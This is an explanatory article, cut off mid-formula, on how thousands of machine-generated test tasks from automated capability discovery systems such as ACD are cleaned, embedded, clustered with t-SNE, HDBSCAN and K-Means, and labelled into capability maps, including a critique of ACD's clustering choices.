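# Turning thousands of machine-generated test tasks into readable capability maps

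## What automated discovery produces and what a capability map adds

Automated capability discovery uses a language model to write tests for language models. People usually find out what a new model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed scoring, and by playing with it until something surprising happens. Benchmarks take a lot of human labour and cover only what their designers thought of. Playing with a model turns up more unusual behaviour but rarely leaves an orderly record. Automated discovery has a machine do this exploration, so it can try thousands of small tests and keep every result.

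Reading thousands of small programs and the answers to them is tedious, and a single average score would discard most of what the run found. A capability map is one way to summarize the results. Software groups similar tests, a language model usually names the groups, and the map shows the tested model's success rate beside each name.

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) presents a system of this kind, Automated Capability Discovery (ACD). Its prompts, settings, result tables and a sample report are published, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B) date from 2024, so the scores illustrate the method but don't show what current systems can do.

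### How ACD works

A scientist model generates tests for a subject model to complete. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did in the main experiment. The scientist model writes the tests as task families. Each family is a short Python program that contains two related tasks, the instructions for each, and a rule that scores an answer 1 or 0. Accepted families go into an archive.

A run begins with a few trivial families in the archive. In each round, the scientist model receives a prompt with the full code of one family that the subject model solved and summaries of others from the archive. It is instructed to write a new family, preferably one that could reveal a surprising ability or failure. The scientist model replies with its reasoning, then a name, a description, the capability the family is meant to measure, a guess at how hard humans would find the task, and the code.

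The draft then goes through up to five rounds of revision. ACD tries it on the subject model and returns the outcome to the scientist model, which is asked to check whether the code runs, whether the instructions give away the answer, and whether the subject model could score without doing the intended work. The scientist model repairs the family, or makes it harder or easier, and marks it as done once it has nothing left to fix. ACD saves only families marked as done. The scores counted later therefore come from tests already shaped by the subject model's performance.

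ACD then checks whether the family is new. It turns the family's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and finds the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares the new family with these five and decides whether it is "interestingly new". The prompt defines that phrase fairly loosely. It mentions subject area, difficulty, capability and whether the subject model succeeded, so a family on a familiar topic can still be added because of an unexpected failure.

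The subject model attempts each task five times, reasoning in writing before each answer, and ACD sets the threshold for success at 60 percent. Code checks the answer when a task has only one correct answer. A judge model, also GPT-4o, grades open-ended work such as stories and arguments. The archive keeps both successes and failures, since both are findings.

In the main run, GPT-4o wrote the tests, took them, decided which were new and marked many of the answers. Lu and colleagues found that the marking largely agreed with human judgments, but the process is still circular.

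### One record, field by field

ACD compares families using a six-line summary that omits most of the code. The simplest case is "Hello World", a trivial family of the kind that starts the archive.

| Field | Content for "Hello World" |
|---|---|
| Name | hello_world |
| Description | return a greeting string |
| Capability being measured | basic string manipulation |
| Estimated human difficulty | a number from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult); the paper prints none for this family |
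| Example instruction | "Please repeat the following message exactly as it is: 'Hello, world!'" |
| Result | whether the subject model succeeded; the paper prints none for this family |

The code behind the record contains a second task with the message "Greetings, universe!". Its scoring rule strips stray spaces from the answer and gives a score of 1 if the result matches the message exactly.

The capability line is open to some doubt. Repeating a greeting is labelled string manipulation, but it could equally be labelled instruction following. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which proposes a classification of language-model capabilities, points out that a task may draw on several capabilities and that very different tasks may draw on the same one. Both the capability line and the difficulty rating are the scientist model's own assessments of its test.

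### From 1,330 records to 25 clusters

In the main run, GPT-4o made 5,000 proposals, of which 1,330 families survived. (Lu and colleagues often write "tasks" where they mean families.) The run cost about $450, or 9 cents per proposal and 34 cents per family kept. It stopped because it reached its limit, while around a fifth of GPT-4o's proposals were still passing the novelty check.

A clustering method then put the 1,330 families into 25 clusters. A cluster is a group of tasks whose embeddings lie close together, which doesn't guarantee that the group makes sense to a person. A language model gave each cluster a short name, called a label. GPT-4o passed all 41 families in the cluster labeled "Legal text interpretation, argumentation, and contract drafting". The cluster labeled "Advanced mathematical reasoning and multi-step problem-solving" has 31 families and a success rate of 54.8 percent.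 The largest cluster, with 185 families, is labeled "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning" and seems to be a mix of tasks that didn't fit elsewhere.

The capability map consists of the clusters and the subject model's results. Unlike the raw archive, it shows how performance varies by area. GPT-4o passed every task in some areas but failed nearly half the time in another. The overall success rate, about 89 percent when calculated from the cluster table, would on its own suggest a model with few weaknesses.

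ACD's 25 clusters form a flat list. A taxonomy is a set of named categories, often arranged in levels. One could build a small taxonomy from ACD's clusters by putting advanced mathematics and mathematical and logical proofs, which are now two clusters, under the heading "mathematics". *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* sorts existing evaluation studies into a taxonomy with 91 subskills at its lowest level, and finds that a domain can look well covered even though most of its studies concentrate on a single subskill. Similarly, a big cluster can suggest broad coverage even though most of its tasks test the same subskill.

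Finally, a capability report is a written summary of the map with selected examples. In ACD, the scientist model also writes this report. For each cluster, it picks out the successes and failures it labels as surprising and explains what the cluster's tasks have in common. It then combines these into an overview.

### Who reads a map

Lu and colleagues intend the reports for developers and safety auditors, and they hope a report will flag problems before a company releases a model. These two groups need rather different things from the same map. Lu and colleagues also recommend using ACD alongside existing safety and capability tests and warn against using it as a replacement.

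A developer who sees a low success rate wants to find the failures behind it. In one ACD task, GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. With the exact instructions and reply, a developer can rerun the task, vary it and look for a cause, which the label "puzzle-solving" and a success rate alone would not allow.

To decide whether to trust the map, auditors need the number of families and the scoring rule behind each percentage, the name of the judge model, and a list of what the sorting left out.

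Deciding whether to release a model is the hardest use of a capability map, because the decision depends partly on what is absent from the map. If there is no cluster on breaking into computer systems, that may only mean that the scientist model never tested for it. The person deciding also needs to know whether an alarming failure or success would happen again on a second try, which a map from a single run cannot show.

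### How a map differs from a benchmark

People who build a benchmark choose the categories first. They decide to test school mathematics, for example, then write or collect questions and freeze them. On ACD's map, the categories came after the tasks. The map has an unplanned cooking cluster of 32 families because GPT-4o kept proposing recipes and judging them interestingly new. Automated systems can also start with categories. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a system in which language models divide a domain into capabilities and then generate tasks for each.

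Sampling is the more serious difference. An opinion poll's results apply beyond the people polled because the pollster drew them from a known population. ACD's 1,330 families were not drawn from a known population. One model generated them and adjusted them in view of the results, and a filter removed any that looked too familiar. The 54.8 percent for advanced mathematics is therefore GPT-4o's success rate on these 31 families, not an estimate of how often it gets advanced mathematics right.

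The map depends heavily on which scientist model invents the tasks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet inventing them and GPT-4o still taking them, ACD kept 2,873 task families in 46 clusters, including "Quantum Biology and Computational System Design" and "Designing Alien Communication and Language Systems". This map has no cluster for cooking. A reader who saw only the two lists of labels would be unlikely to guess that both maps describe the same subject model.

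It is also hard to say what population the questions in many benchmarks represent, but every model gets the same questions, so two models can at least be compared. Maps from separate runs can't be compared this way. GPT-4o passed 70.2 percent of the puzzle cluster in its own run, and Llama 3 8B passed 28.0 percent in a run that GPT-4o conducted on it, but the puzzles were different, and the scientist model had adapted their difficulty to each subject. For a direct comparison, Lu and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B all 1,330 families from the GPT-4o run with the instructions and scoring unchanged. This uses the archive as a benchmark, and an uneven one, since GPT-4o had tailored the tasks to itself.

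### What newer systems produce

AC/DC (Assessment Coevolving with Diverse Capabilities) uses a simplified task format like ACD's and also evolves the models being tested. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) start with a few small models and merge them to produce new ones. A scientist model makes tasks harder, easier or different depending on how many of the current models pass them. This produces two archives, one of tasks and one of models. Each model has a skill vector, a row of ones and zeros that records which tasks it solved. Coverage is the share of questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly.

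Coverage is a generous measure because a group of eight models gets eight chances at each question. By this measure, groups of eight were about 3 percent ahead of GPT-4o on average, but they fell about 7 percent behind when a selection method had to choose one of the eight answers. Three expert reviewers examined 47 of the tasks and rated 97.8 percent correct and 68.9 percent unlike standard benchmark material, compared with 10.2 percent for a set of real benchmark tasks. AC/DC removes tasks that no model could solve, so a map of its archive would tend to miss weaknesses that all the models share.

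Other systems search for failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one wrong answer, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common cause. Its search starts with questions from existing benchmarks and concentrates on areas where errors recur. Grok 4.1 Fast got 47 percent of the probes wrong in the search that started from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark. Because the search targets errors, this rate reflects the search as much as the model and is not an MMLU score.

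*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied automated discovery to agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out work in several steps. It tested 22 combinations of model and surrounding software, using 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. Starting from 14 benchmark tasks, the system built 347 test environments, collected 1,244 failures and condensed them into 536 descriptions of failure modes. One describes agents that keep researching until time runs out and never create the file they had to deliver.

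ProbeAgent groups only failures, so it shows how an agent goes wrong but not in which areas it is reliable. Its search also adapts to each agent as it runs, and Huang and colleagues say explicitly that the failure counts are not matched comparisons. In the same surrounding software, Claude Opus 5 accumulated 55 failures and the older Claude Opus 4.8 only 11, but this difference doesn't show that the newer model is worse.

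### The order of work

Whichever system fills the archive, the work that turns it into a usable map runs in much the same order:

1. Prepare the records: remove broken and duplicate tasks, and choose which fields to compare.
2. Group the tasks by similarity.
3. Name the groups and, if it helps, arrange them in levels.
4. Put each group's success rate beside its name, then write the report and choose its examples.
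5. Have people check the tasks, the labels and the scores.
6. Retest any pattern that matters, with new tasks written for that purpose.

Retesting can be a large job. *FailureScope* (2026), which sorts model failures into clusters, retested 15 of its clusters with 1,098 newly generated tasks, graded by difficulty.

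## Preparing the records and choosing what to compare

Before software can group the tasks, someone has to decide which records to keep and which part of each record to compare. Both choices change the success rates on the finished map. Readers can mistake a broken task for a weakness of the subject model, or ten copies of one task for ten findings. The text chosen for embedding matters even more, because it determines which tasks the software treats as similar.

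Every task also needs a permanent identifier, so that readers can trace a point on the map back to the task's instructions, answer and score. A table should store the identifier with the task's full results, including each attempt, because ACD's verdicts count a task that the subject model solved three times out of five the same as one it solved every time.

### Removing broken tasks

A failure in ACD's archive can come from faulty scoring code, because a crash scores 0, just as a wrong answer from the subject model does. Lu and colleagues remind the scientist model in its prompt that an earlier task may have failed because of faulty code. Human reviewers found 92.2 percent of the tasks they checked from the main run clear and valid. At that rate, around 100 of the 1,330 families would be doubtful.

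Crashes are easy to catch by running each scoring rule on one answer known to be correct and one known to be wrong. If the code breaks or either score is wrong, the family can be set aside. Judge models are harder to check. In one example from Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly solved 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0, answering 1 and −2.5, but the judge marked it wrong. They attribute some errors of this kind to fragile parsing of the reply. A few such errors can noticeably change the pass rate of a small cluster. GPT-4o passed 17 of the 31 families in the advanced mathematics cluster, and if just two of the 14 failures were scoring mistakes, its true pass rate would be 61.3 percent instead of 54.8.

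Some tasks have faults that no code check would find. In one failure that Lu and colleagues highlight, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog," capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer still contained "Dog", and ACD counted it as a failure. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so if the third step is read as case-sensitive, there was nothing to replace and GPT-4o's answer was correct.

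Successes can be just as doubtful. In another highlighted task, GPT-4o had to work out a solid object from three flat views. The front view seems to show a square 4 units high with a triangle of 3 units on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total of 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and ACD recorded a success.

Whoever cleans the archive should examine passes as carefully as failures, because correcting only the failures would raise the success rate even if errors were equally common in both. They should also list removed tasks separately, with the reason for each removal, so that an auditor can dispute it.

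### Duplicates

Duplicates distort a map because each copy counts as a separate family. Adding ten reworded copies of one failed problem to the advanced mathematics cluster would lower its success rate from 54.8 to 41.5 percent, even though they are not evidence of a new weakness in the subject model. Ten copies of a solved problem would raise the rate to 65.9 percent. ACD's settings require at least 16 families for a cluster, so 16 versions of the same riddle could form their own labeled cluster.

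ACD's novelty check keeps many near-copies out of the archive, but it can miss some, and it works only within a single run. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models for wider coverage. They also ran GPT-4o three times from different random starting points, with 500 proposals each time, and the tasks covered much the same areas. Anyone who merges such archives will have to check for duplicates again.

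Exact copies are easy to find by comparing instructions. *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with three collections of real user requests before applying EvalTree, a method for sorting test questions by skill and finding a model's weak areas. Identifying near-copies takes some judgment. One way is to embed the instructions alone, list the closest pairs, and have a person or a model decide which pairs test the same thing. It's usually better to give near-copies a shared ID and count them as one than to delete them, because a failure that recurs across ten rewordings is stronger evidence than one that appears once.

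As a related safeguard, Clio, Anthropic's system for summarizing how people use its assistant Claude, discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The purpose is privacy, but counting separate origins would also be useful for test tasks. The scientist model writes each ACD family after seeing the code of an earlier one, so a cluster of 30 families that all descend from one ancestor may cover less than its size suggests.

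### Deciding what "similar" means

Comparing tasks by subject matter can group them differently than comparing them by skill. For example, finding a checkmate in two moves and writing a short story about a chess player are both about chess. But a comparison by skill would group the checkmate with planning the shortest route for a courier who has to visit five towns, because both require searching through possible sequences of steps, and would group the story with other stories.

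Suppose a model writes a good story but fails both puzzles. It scores 50 percent on chess and 0 percent on travel in a map by subject, and 0 percent on planning and 100 percent on writing in a map by skill. Both maps are accurate. The map by skill is more useful to a developer looking for the cause of the failures, but someone building a chess tutor might prefer the map by subject.

The choice of embedded text decides which of these maps comes out. The table uses made-up entries for the checkmate task.

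| What goes into the embedding | Text for the checkmate task | Likely neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | Name, description, capability, difficulty, instructions, outcome | Hard to predict |
| A statement of skill | "Searching ahead for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal" | The courier's route |
| One chosen attribute: topic | "Chess" | The chess story |
| One chosen attribute: kind of request | "Solve a puzzle" | The courier's route |
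| Freely listed features, each embedded separately | "Chess"; "one correct answer"; "needs planning ahead" | The story for "chess", the courier's route for the others |

ACD embeds its six-line summary of the whole record. This takes the least work, since the scientist model has already written nearly all of the summary, and nobody has to decide in advance what matters. But the embedding mixes subject and skill in proportions that nobody chose. Several paragraphs of instructions probably outweigh a one-word capability line, such as "creativity" for one story-writing task.

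EvalTree embeds only a phrase describing the skill each question requires. GPT-4o mini writes the phrase after reading the question and its correct solution, with instructions to leave out anything specific to the question. EvalTree then embeds the phrase with text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that ACD also uses. It does not use the test results until it has finished sorting the questions. On a mathematics benchmark, the resulting map showed that GPT-4o mini scored 75.1 percent on counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1 percent on using trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

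There is good reason to group tasks by skill rather than by subject. Wu, Silwal and Zhang (2026) point out in *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* that "Mathematics" covers both facts a model can recall and long derivations, while tasks that need the same kind of derivation are scattered across subjects. A success rate for such a mixed group would be a poor guide to how a model will do on the next task in it.

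But a skill statement is a guess about how to solve the task, and the subject model may solve it differently. One of ACD's highlighted successes is the 3×3 magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A model writing skill statements would probably mention satisfying several constraints at once, but the square appears in many books and GPT-4o could have remembered it. The method also needs a correct solution to read, and many machine-generated tasks don't come with one. Two of the benchmarks Zeng and colleagues used supply only final answers, so they used GPT-4o mini's own responses as the solutions and acknowledge that these may contain errors.

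Clio extracts several attributes from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns, but embeds only one, which the analyst can choose. For their main analysis, Tamkin and colleagues embedded a description of the task the user wanted done. The other attributes can still be used to sort and colour the finished clusters, for example by how often Claude refused. Embedding a different attribute produces a different map. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, so separate maps of ACD's archive by subject and by skill should be affordable.

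Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it recovered the right categories with 94 percent accuracy. This is good evidence for grouping by topic but weaker evidence for grouping by skill, where people may well disagree about the right answer. Embedding one attribute also reveals patterns only in that attribute, so it can miss patterns in attributes nobody thought to ask about.

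A more open approach is to have a language model list perhaps ten or twenty notable features of each record. Software then embeds each feature separately and clusters the features, so a task can appear in many clusters. This could reveal patterns that no one would have asked about, such as a weakness on tasks that include a worked example, but it also produces many trivial features ("uses bullet points"). If the language model's input includes the subject model's reply, it may list "arithmetic mistake", and the clusters will then partly reflect the outcome. Listing and clustering the features of the instructions separately from those of the reply avoids this.

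When a map reports success rates, grouping tasks by a skill statement or a single chosen attribute is easier to defend than grouping them by the whole record, because a reader can see what the tasks in each group have in common. The whole record is fine for a first look.

### The outcome in ACD's embedding

Two of the six lines that ACD embeds for each task give the estimated difficulty of its family and whether the subject model succeeded. The paper's main text mentions only embedding each task's description, but an appendix prints all six lines and lists clustering as one of their uses. If the outcome line pulls tasks with the same result slightly closer together, the clusters will partly sort tasks by result, and part of each cluster's success rate will come from how the cluster was formed.

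Suppose an archive holds 40 very similar logic puzzles, and the subject model solved 20 of them with no pattern to which ones. Any division by content gives clusters with success rates near 50 percent, while a division by outcome gives one cluster at 100 percent and another at 0. GPT-4o labels each cluster from the tasks' names, descriptions and capability lines, without their results, so it would give two different names to one kind of puzzle. A reader would then conclude that the subject model had mastered one kind and couldn't do the other.

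ACD's actual clusters are far less extreme, but they could show a milder version of the same effect. Four of the 25 clusters, containing 168 families in total, have no failures. They cover dialogue, legal texts, metaphors and recipes. GPT-4o may have passed everything in these areas, or the outcome line may have moved a few failed legal tasks, for example, into a neighbouring cluster. The published table would look the same in both cases. The gap between advanced mathematics, at 54.8 percent, and mathematical and logical proofs, at 90.5 percent, has the same two possible explanations.

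The paper doesn't give the size of the effect, and it may be small. The outcome is a single word in a text that is mostly about the task. The difficulty line can only distort success rates if rated difficulty goes together with success, and in the human survey ACD's automated success rate hardly changed with the difficulty that people assigned. (The embedded rating comes from the scientist model, though, and may behave differently.)

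Including the outcome may also help because ACD's novelty check uses the same embeddings. If a model solves one arithmetic task but fails another with almost the same wording, those are two separate findings for a developer, and the outcome line helps keep their embeddings distinct.

Results can also show what a task demands when its wording doesn't. Wu and colleagues tested this by grouping queries by their text and by which of two models gave the better answer, with an adjustable weight for the text. They then used the groups to predict how models would rank on queries left out of the grouping, and measured how much the predicted rankings improved.

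| Gain in ranking quality on the SPROUT benchmark (%) | Groups from text only | Groups from results only | Groups from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text of the new query available | 10.5 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| Text plus one comparison of two models on the new query | 14.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 |

When Wu and colleagues had only the text of a new query, adding results to the grouping helped by about one point. The improvement was large when they also had one comparison between two models on that query. Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

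This supports using results in the grouping, but under conditions that ACD doesn't meet. Wu and colleagues compared many models, so two queries could be alike in which models did well on them. ACD has one verdict from one subject model, so its outcome line can only add that the model passed both tasks or failed both. Wu and colleagues also set the weight of the text explicitly and tested the groups on comparisons they hadn't used to form them, while ACD's success rates describe the same families that formed the clusters. The simplest remedy is to use two texts, one that includes the outcome for the novelty check, where it is useful, and one that omits it for the map.

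The archive is public, so anyone can check how much the difficulty and outcome lines matter by removing them, embedding the 1,330 families again, clustering them with the same settings, and comparing the two maps. If the outcome line affected the grouping, the clusters with 100 percent success should now include a few failures, and the success rates of the weakest clusters should move towards the overall 89 percent. Some families will change clusters anyway, since small changes in the text can shift the boundaries.

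A clearer test is to restore the outcome lines but assign them to families at random, then embed and cluster again. The shuffled outcomes are unrelated to the tasks, so if the clusters still separate families marked as successes from those marked as failures more than chance would, the outcome lines themselves are causing the separation.

### Tasks that need several skills

Most clustering methods assign each task to at most one cluster, even if the task needs several skills. ACD prompts the scientist model not to combine too many concepts in one task, but this doesn't always work. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the tasks, one cluster was labeled "Quantum-inspired music composition and cognitive modeling".

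In one of that run's tasks, GPT-4o had to make a cipher by assigning every letter of the alphabet to one of ten colour words, and then encode "THE QUICK BROWN FOX". It used the names of animals instead of colours. This was a failure to follow instructions, but it would probably count as a failure at ciphers on a map that gives each task only one place. If the model fails many tasks this way, the failures are spread over a dozen clusters, and the weakness in following instructions may not be visible in any of them. EvalTree has the same limitation because it sorts each question into a single position.

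The alternative is to allow several labels per question. QualEval, an earlier method, has a language model propose a fixed number of capabilities, for example 20, and then assigns each question to some of them. This is expensive because a model has to rate every question against every capability. When Zeng and colleagues compared QualEval with EvalTree on a mathematics benchmark, using each to look for 20 weaknesses, QualEval's model costs were about eight times as high.

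Giving a task several labels also complicates the counting. If the cipher task counts fully under both ciphers and following instructions, the category sizes add up to more than the number of tasks, and one failure lowers two success rates. Wu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each query among several clusters, with shares that add up to 1. The cipher task might then count as 0.6 of a task under ciphers and 0.4 under following instructions.

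Shares still don't show which skill caused the model to fail. To find out, someone has to read the reply or split the score into separate checks. For the cipher, one check could test whether the answer uses only the ten colour words, and another whether the encoded message matches the key.

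## Grouping the tasks

Once every task has an embedding, software can group the tasks by how far apart their embeddings lie. The model that ACD and EvalTree use, text-embedding-3-small, turns each text into 1,536 numbers, so an archive is a cloud of points in a space with 1,536 dimensions. There is no single correct way to divide such a cloud. ACD flattens it into a picture and finds the crowded regions. EvalTree splits the whole collection into groups, then splits each group again. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SKILLVERSE*, work in the opposite direction, starting with single items and merging the closest ones. (A language model can also propose the categories, which is closer to naming than to measuring distance.)

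### Flattening the cloud with t-SNE

Lu and colleagues reduce the 1,536 dimensions to two with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008. It works in three steps:

1. For each task, t-SNE converts the distances to all other tasks into probabilities. A bell curve centred on the task gives near neighbours a high probability and distant tasks almost none. t-SNE adjusts the width of each task's curve until the task has a chosen effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. ACD sets it to 50.
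2. t-SNE places one point per task on a plane and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances there. The curve is now 1 / (1 + distance²), which falls off more slowly.
3. It moves the points in small steps, 3,000 of them in ACD, to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first.

The mismatch that t-SNE reduces is a sum over all pairs of tasks:

mismatch = Σ p × log(p / q)

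Here p is a pair's probability in the original space and q is its probability in the picture. Close neighbours have a large p, so the sum grows quickly if the picture separates them. For a distant pair, p is almost zero, so the pair's own term adds little to the sum. t-SNE is therefore good at keeping neighbours together but preserves little other information.

### What the picture distorts

The distances between groups in the picture are unreliable. Two groups that are fairly different and two that have nothing in common both have a p close to zero, so the picture may show them equally far apart, or even in the wrong order. Even if ACD's picture shows legal tasks closer to philosophy than to recipes, a reader can't conclude that they are more like philosophy.

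Density is also unreliable, which matters more here because ACD's next step depends on it. Suppose an archive has 100 almost identical greeting tasks and, far from them, 100 loosely related science tasks. t-SNE gives every task about 50 neighbours, using narrow curves for the greetings and wide ones for the science tasks. If the distances among the science tasks were ten times as large, their curves would become ten times as wide, and the probabilities would stay the same. So the picture would show two similar blobs, although one group is tight and the other loose.

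t-SNE also tends to pull small groups towards larger ones. In a group of 20 similar tasks, each task has only 19 neighbours in its group, so at a perplexity of 50 t-SNE has to widen the curve until tasks from other groups count too. Fifteen of ACD's 25 clusters have fewer than 50 families.

The neat appearance of the finished picture is no evidence for the clusters either. ACD finds its clusters in the flattened picture and then colours the same picture by cluster, so the colours are bound to form neat patches. One of the settings confirms that ACD clusters after flattening. ACD merges clusters that separate at a distance below 2, but embeddings from text-embedding-3-small have length 1 and can never be more than 2 apart, so this setting would merge everything in the original space.

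Clustering the two-dimensional t-SNE map still has practical advantages. t-SNE evens out differences in density, which makes groups easier to separate, and clustering in two dimensions is fast. Density is harder to estimate in 1,536 dimensions because distances between points tend to become more alike, so a method that looks for dense regions there will often leave many tasks ungrouped.

A compromise is to reduce the dimensions less drastically. umap-learn's *Using UMAP for Clustering*, a tutorial for another dimension-reduction tool, notes that HDBSCAN, the clustering method ACD uses, scales somewhat poorly with the number of dimensions. The tutorial therefore reduces a set of images of handwritten digits to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and this preserves most of the variation. The same could be done for ACD's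 archive, with t-SNE used only to draw the result. Some clusters would then look scattered in the picture, but that would at least show readers that the grouping is separate from the picture.

### Finding dense regions with HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN treats a cluster as a crowded region with emptier space around it. The chapter *HDBSCAN* explains this using a density level, λ. Each connected region where the density is above λ is a cluster. Raising λ breaks large clusters into smaller ones, much as a rising sea turns a mountain range into islands. The clusters at all levels form a tree.

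An archive contains points and no ready-made density, so HDBSCAN has to estimate density from distances. It first finds each task's core distance, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The setting for k is called minimum samples, and ACD uses 4. (Some implementations, including the one by Kanaries, count the task itself, so that 4 means the third neighbour.) A small core distance means that the task is in a crowd. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance d between any two tasks a and b with their mutual reachability distance:

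d_reach(a, b) = max{ core(a), core(b), d(a, b) }

Suppose task a is in a crowd and has a core distance of 0.3, while task b is isolated and has a core distance of 2.5. If they are 1 apart, their mutual reachability distance is 2.5. Two tasks in the crowd that are 1 apart, with core distances of 0.3 and 0.4, keep a distance of 1. The formula therefore pushes isolated tasks further from everything else, so a stray task is less likely to link two separate groups.

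HDBSCAN next connects all the tasks by the shortest possible network of links and removes the links one by one, starting with the longest. When removing a link breaks off a group of tasks, HDBSCAN records the group as a new cluster if it has at least the minimum cluster size; otherwise, its tasks drop out of the cluster they belonged to.

This leaves a tree of candidate clusters from which HDBSCAN has to choose. ACD uses a rule called excess of mass, which favours clusters that keep many members over a wide range of densities. A large cluster stays whole if its score is higher than the combined score of the smaller clusters inside it. Tasks outside the chosen clusters are unassigned. The Python library that Lu and colleagues name, hdbscan, labels these tasks −1, according to its *API Reference*.

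| ACD setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (t-SNE) | 50 | Effective number of neighbours that shape each task's place in the picture |
| Minimum cluster size | 16 | Smallest group that can become a cluster |
| Minimum samples | 4 | Neighbour used to measure crowding; higher values leave more tasks unassigned |
| Selection distance | 2 | Clusters that separate below this distance merge again |

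According to hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions*, minimum samples equals the minimum cluster size unless the user changes it, and lower values leave fewer tasks unassigned. ACD's choice of 4 instead of 16 should therefore keep more tasks on the map. The selection distance is harder to justify in terms of the tasks because it is measured in the t-SNE picture. Changing the perplexity can rescale the picture, and a distance of 2 would then merge different clusters.

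The library also gives each task a membership strength and each cluster a persistence score, from 0 for a cluster that barely exists to 1 for one that persists at every distance. ACD's published tables include neither. A persistence column would let readers tell a stable cluster from one that a small change in settings might remove.

### What a minimum size of 16 hides

An ability that appears in only five families can't have its own cluster on ACD's map, however clearly the five belong together. The families end up unassigned or inside a larger cluster.

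A cluster's success rate can hide a complete failure at one kind of task. GPT-4o passed 73 of the 104 families in ACD's puzzle cluster, or 70.2 percent. Suppose that five of the 104 were about ciphers and that GPT-4o failed all five. Without them, it would have passed 73 of 99, or 73.7 percent, which is only 3.5 points higher.

The obvious remedy, a lower minimum cluster size, has two drawbacks. The default in scikit-learn, another Python library with a version of HDBSCAN, is 5. But scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* warns that values that are too small produce false sub-clusters, while larger ones work better with noisy data. Even if a cluster of five tasks is real, its success rate is unreliable, because one scoring error changes it by 20 percentage points.

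The right minimum cluster size depends on what the map is for. Sixteen seems reasonable for an overview. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous abilities could group the archive a second time with a minimum of 4 or 5 and treat the small clusters as leads, without reporting their success rates. The minimum should also depend on the size of the archive. Sixteen families make up 1.2 percent of the archive from GPT-4o's main run, but only 0.6 percent of the 2,873 families that Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced.

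### Where are ACD's unassigned tasks?

HDBSCAN normally leaves some tasks out of its clusters, but the cluster sizes in ACD's table for the main run add up to 1,330, the number of families in the archive. The cluster sizes in the table for the run on Llama 3 8B add up to 1,395, which is also the whole archive. Neither table has a row for unassigned tasks.

The largest cluster may be the missing row. In the main run it has 185 families, 13.9 percent of the archive, and is labelled "Creative generation, logic puzzles, and computational reasoning". The largest cluster in the Llama run has 145 families and is labelled "Creative and Technical Generation Across Modalities". In Claude's run, it has 382 families and is labelled "Creative interdisciplinary design and analysis across multiple domains". A language model might produce any of these names for families left out of every cluster. If the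 labelling code treated −1 as just another cluster number, it would have sent those families to GPT-4o with a request to name what they had in common.

The table of contents in the sample report that Lu and colleagues print lists 23 of the 25 clusters. The cluster with 185 families is missing, as it would be if it held unassigned tasks and the report skipped them. But the recipe cluster is also missing, and it looks ordinary, so the list may be incomplete for some other reason.

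Innocent explanations are also possible. The hdbscan documentation describes data that are essentially one large blob with a few small groups around it, and HDBSCAN can return such a blob as a single cluster. Excess of mass selection tends to pick large clusters, and the selection distance merges some that would otherwise stay separate. Lu and colleagues could also have assigned each leftover task to its nearest cluster afterwards, which would make the totals match. GPT-4o passed 89.7 percent of the 185 families, close to the overall rate of 89 percent, but any broad mixture would probably give a similar result, so the success rate doesn't help decide between the explanations.

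The paper doesn't report whether ACD's largest cluster consists of the tasks that HDBSCAN couldn't place, and the question remains open. Lu and colleagues' public repository contains the discovered tasks and the visualization script, so someone could repeat the clustering and count the unplaced tasks, which HDBSCAN labels −1. They would need to check which implementation of HDBSCAN the script uses, because the paper names the hdbscan library, but the repository's requirements include scikit-learn and not hdbscan.

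If the 185 families are leftovers, the map has 24 clusters and about one task in seven lies outside them. A task unlike all the others may be the only evidence of an unusual ability, so the map should give leftovers their own row, with their number and success rate, and someone should read at least a sample.

### Splitting from the top with K-Means

Zeng and colleagues' EvalTree builds its map without a picture, using K-Means to cluster the embeddings of its skill phrases directly. The user chooses a number of groups, k, and the software picks k starting points as centres. It assigns each task to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its tasks, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

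K-Means works best when groups are compact, roughly round and similar in width. It can cut a long, thin group in half. It also assigns every task to a group, so an odd task goes into the nearest group and affects that group's success rate.

Someone still has to choose k, and EvalTree automates this with the silhouette score, which compares how close a task is to its own group and to the next nearest one. For task i:

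s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{ a(i), b(i) }

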